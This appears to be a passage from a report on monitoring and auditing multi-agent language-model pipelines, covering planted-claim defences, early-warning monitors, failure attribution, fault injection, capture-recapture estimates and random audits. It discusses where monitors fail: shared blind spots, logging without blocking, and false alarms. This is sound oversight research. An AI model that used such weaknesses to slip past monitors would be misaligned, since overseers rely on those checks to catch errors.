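| Lineage layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Lineage layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Lineage layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The guard looks fairly safe in the first column mostly because it stopped the work. The lineage layer removed individual claims and let the rest of the message through. But it had some weak results that its averages don't show. In one framework with a central coordinator, the fast mode blocked only 58% of the claims falsely presented as company policy.

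Detection without blocking achieved almost nothing. When the researchers switched off only the blocking, 3.1% of the final results were free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. A monitor that only logs warnings can therefore be useless in an unattended pipeline unless something else stops the run.

The layer can also replay the messages of a finished run to find where a claim entered, even if the system that produced the run never used the layer. This would help an auditor who has already found an error.

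The method is less promising for misreadings. The planted claims were false, and the researchers had built a knowledge base to check claims against, but in the licence run every figure has a genuine source. The claim that the increase is within the cap would trace back to last year's bill, the vendor's offer and the manager's sentence. The layer would catch the error only if its models detected that "price" is ambiguous in that sentence.

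### Having two models read the same instruction

Another approach is to give the manager's sentence to a second model, preferably from a different company, without showing it the first agent's work. Each model turns the sentence into a rule, and a program applies both rules to a range of invented offers. If the results differ for any offer, the program sends the manager a question.

Suppose each model misreads 10% of instructions. If their errors are independent, the comparison exposes 90% of the agent's misreadings, because the second model reads those instructions correctly. If half of each model's errors are shared, as in the earlier example of the five voting agents, the comparison exposes only about 47%. The lower figure is closer to what one should expect, because the errors of leading models are strongly correlated.

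Pitre and colleagues found that teams running on one model recovered from errors less often than mixed teams, and they suggest that single-model teams share blind spots. But they note in an appendix that the two kinds of team answered different questions, so the comparison is poor evidence. The studies of correlated errors described earlier give a better reason to mix models.

### Watching agents change their answers

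When agents discuss a question over several rounds, a monitor can follow their answers without reading their arguments. Pitre and colleagues trained an early-warning model on 304 debates, one correct and one incorrect for each of 152 questions. After every round, the model predicted whether a particular error would begin in the next. It received no message text, only 40 figures about the answers so far, such as how evenly the group was split, how many agents had switched, whether any had switched back, and how confident they claimed to be.

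The main measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random round just before the error than to a random round that isn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the early-warning model with GPT-4.1-mini, which read the messages and judged whether each error was about to begin.

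| Error | AUROC, early-warning model | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | Early-warning model: correct warnings | Early-warning model: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.75 | 0.57 | 60% | 69% |
| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 0.78 | 0.58 | 52% | 70% |
| Failure to recover after an agent answers "unknown" | 0.96 | 0.79 | 88% | 74% |

GPT-4.1-mini could answer only yes or no, so it couldn't express degrees of risk, which puts it at a disadvantage on AUROC. But on all three, it also caught fewer errors, and a smaller share of its warnings were correct.

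The paper's introduction claims "very high recall", meaning that the monitors catch nearly all errors, but in the table the model missed more than a quarter of each kind. The two sets of errors are partly different. High recall is also easy to achieve on its own. A rule that warns whenever agents disagree caught 97% of the cases of premature consensus, but only 45% of its warnings were correct. Random warnings would have been correct about as often, because 44% of the debates contained the error.

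The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because this error always follows a visible event. A rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" caught 92% of these errors, and 74% of its warnings were correct.

A language model labelled the errors, and when it labelled debates for premature consensus twice, it gave the same label both times in only 81% of them. Pitre and colleagues also didn't test whether acting on the warnings improves the final answers.

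The method needs a series of answers, but the second licence agent gives only one. Five agents that all misread "price" would agree in the first round and have no reason to change their answers.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Attribution methods are designed to identify which agent and which step caused a run to fail, once the failure is known. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that researchers score the two separately because an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

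*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 agent systems. The best method tested identified the agent that caused the failure in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Locating the step where the error occurred remains harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on Who&When, but step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method. With a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that most predictions for automatically generated systems were within five steps of the error, while many for hand-built systems were more than 30 steps away. *DeFA* (2026) also counts predictions within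 one or three steps of the error, which is reasonable if a person will read the surrounding messages anyway.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids disputes about which step was responsible. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the new run only if it failed. They did this for 12,326 runs. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it excludes misreadings that happen to do no harm, such as the renewal at $103 a seat.

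### Raising an alarm during the run

Attribution would come too late for the licence renewal, because the company has already signed. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to audit runs as they happen. After each step, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm, without access to later steps or the result.

The researchers assembled about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding, and tasks that required searching and using tools. They trained the model on about 85% of these and kept the rest for testing. They removed successful runs in which a later agent had repaired a hidden error. Some failed runs contained planted errors. Others had failed naturally, and a group of language-model judges located the error in each.

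On runs it hadn't seen, the auditor found the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4% of good ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found the step in 54.0% but raised false alarms in 43.2%. The training mainly taught the small model not to flag good runs. Stronger general models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the right answer was Bolton. The trained auditor attributed the error to the search agent but placed it two steps too late. Gemini 3 Flash raised an alarm before the error had happened, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never raised one.

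The auditor also had a higher step accuracy than GPT-4.1 on the older Who&When runs (57.7% against 38.1%). But these percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, which suggests that the researchers scored each model only on runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, the auditor located about as many errors as GPT-4.1 and raised no alarm in more of the failed runs.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success. In the licence run, that step is arguably the first agent's message, because the agent understood the manager and could have added "per seat". But the agent forwarded the sentence accurately, so the definition is useful for finding where a clarification would help but unreliable for identifying which agent made the mistake.

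### When misunderstandings are rare

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose the receivers misunderstand 2% of a pipeline's 10,000 handoffs, and a monitor catches 90% of those misunderstandings but wrongly flags 5% of the other handoffs.

| | Misunderstood | Understood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

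Of the 670 warnings, 180 (27%) are correct. Catching all 200 misunderstandings would raise this share to 29%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%, so a designer who wants more trustworthy warnings should reduce false alarms first.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues used, premature consensus was common, and 60% of the model's warnings about it were correct. These figures imply that the model also gave a warning in about 36% of the debates without premature consensus. If only 5% of debates contained it, about 9% of the warnings would be correct.

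If 200 of 10,000 runs failed, the small auditor that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained would locate the error in 119 of the failed runs and raise 235 false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would locate almost as many errors, 108, but it would raise more than 4,200 false alarms, so only the small auditor would be practical.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on costs. If the manager spends $5 of working time on each warning, 670 warnings cost $3,350. The monitor pays for itself if the 180 misunderstandings it catches would have cost more than about $19 each. But a manager who sees nearly three false warnings for every true one may start to dismiss them without looking.

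A second monitor could check the 670 flagged handoffs. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 162 true warnings and about 25 false ones, so 87% of the remaining warnings would be correct. Missed misunderstandings would rise from 20 to 38. If both monitors used similar models, the second would probably repeat many of the first's false warnings, and the improvement would be smaller.

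### Planting faults to test the monitor

A real company wouldn't know that there were 200 misunderstandings. After checking the warnings, it would know only about the 180 that the monitor caught. To estimate how many the monitor missed, the company can plant faults of its own, called seeded faults, and count how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds 90 of 100, its catch rate is 90%, and the estimated total is 180 / 0.9 = 200.

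Jia and colleagues planted 15 types of fault by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their messages or sending messages to the wrong agents. One type makes a clear instruction vague, for example by replacing "sort by revenue descending" with "organize the data appropriately". Another removes an essential constraint from a plan. For each type, they measured how often the agents reacted to the fault, how often the agents repaired it, and how often the task then succeeded. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records matching traces of a normal run and a run with a planted fault, but people still have to compare the traces.

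The estimated catch rate depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses. Zhou and colleagues examined 8,335 failed runs with planted faults and found that 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble.

| Planted fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
| The meaning is changed | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of a new one | 10.0% |
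| A request for work never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence for the final decision is late or never arrives | 0% |

A company that tested its monitor only with lost messages would get an excellent result but learn nothing about how well the monitor detects misreadings. The experiment also defined failure strictly. It counted one silent case as a failure even though the team gave the right answer, because three required pieces of evidence were missing and the agent that should have checked them accepted the message.

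Seeded faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Testers can plant only the faults they think of, and a tester who knows that "price" has two meanings has probably set up the monitor to look for both. Planted errors can also contain traces of how researchers made them. *BLADE* (2026), for example, had to remove data from its tests that revealed where the errors were. Some datasets leave out errors that later agents repaired, so the remaining ones tend to be more harmful and perhaps easier to notice.

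If the monitor catches 90% of seeded faults but only 60% of natural ones, and it finds 180 natural misunderstandings, then there were 300 in total and it missed 120. The company, using the 90% rate, would estimate a total of 200 and think the monitor had missed only 20.

The automatic checks in Wu's system eventually caught all 16 faults planted in one test, but ten of these replayed known incidents, and the first attempt had exposed gaps. Wu also reviewed 15 real incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them. This is partly due to selection, like the low figure for the unit tests mentioned earlier. Checks added after the incidents would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. This suggests that planted faults are better for testing whether known problems stay fixed than for finding new ones.

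Planted faults can also show whether a check runs at all. For months, 67 of the system's checks had contained no working code and had passed every time. Wu discovered this when a planted fault failed to set off a new check.

### Comparing two monitors

A company can also estimate the number of missed cases from natural misunderstandings alone, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one monitor finds 40 real misunderstandings and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second monitor found 12 of the first one's 40 cases, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all cases, then its own 30 cases are 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

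40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two monitors together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different cases, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Even if the assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be between about 65 and 130.

The main assumption is that a case found by one monitor is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other monitor. The table keeps the totals of 40 and 30 and changes only the overlap.

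| Cases in common | Estimated total | Found by at least one monitor | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 4 | 300 | 66 | 234 |

If both monitors find the same easy cases, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. For example, suppose there are 200 misunderstandings, and both monitors miss 100 of them because they read "price" the same way the agents do. Their results on the remaining cases might still be 40, 30 and 12. The formula would still give 100, and the company would have no sign of the other 100 misunderstandings. Two monitors that run on similar models are likely to have this problem.

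The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor checks numbers and the other checks wording, they may find few of the same cases even when together they missed few. The company also has to remove false warnings before counting, since they inflate each monitor's total and rarely appear in both.

### Auditing at random

A random audit avoids the problem of shared blind spots because the auditor reads handoffs chosen by chance. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 of the 10,000 handoffs and finds 20 misunderstandings, of which the monitor had flagged 18. The monitor's catch rate is then about 90%, which again suggests a total of 200, given the 180 misunderstandings the monitor found. If the monitor had a serious blind spot, the auditor would find more misunderstandings that it had not flagged.

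Reading only the handoffs without a warning takes less work, but it still requires a large sample because only 20 of those 9,330 handoffs are misunderstandings. An auditor who reads 300 has a 52% chance of finding none, and would need to read about 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 300 would still be compatible with about 90 missed cases. A company can get more from the same effort by sampling expensive or irreversible actions more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the total.

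Even a small regular audit can find problems that automatic checks miss. In Wu's system, a person spent 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, and kept finding more silent failures than the automatic checks did.

Like a labelling model, an auditor who reads only the licence trace may share the second agent's misreading. So for at least some of the sampled handoffs, the auditor should ask the manager whether a renewal at $112 a seat was acceptable.
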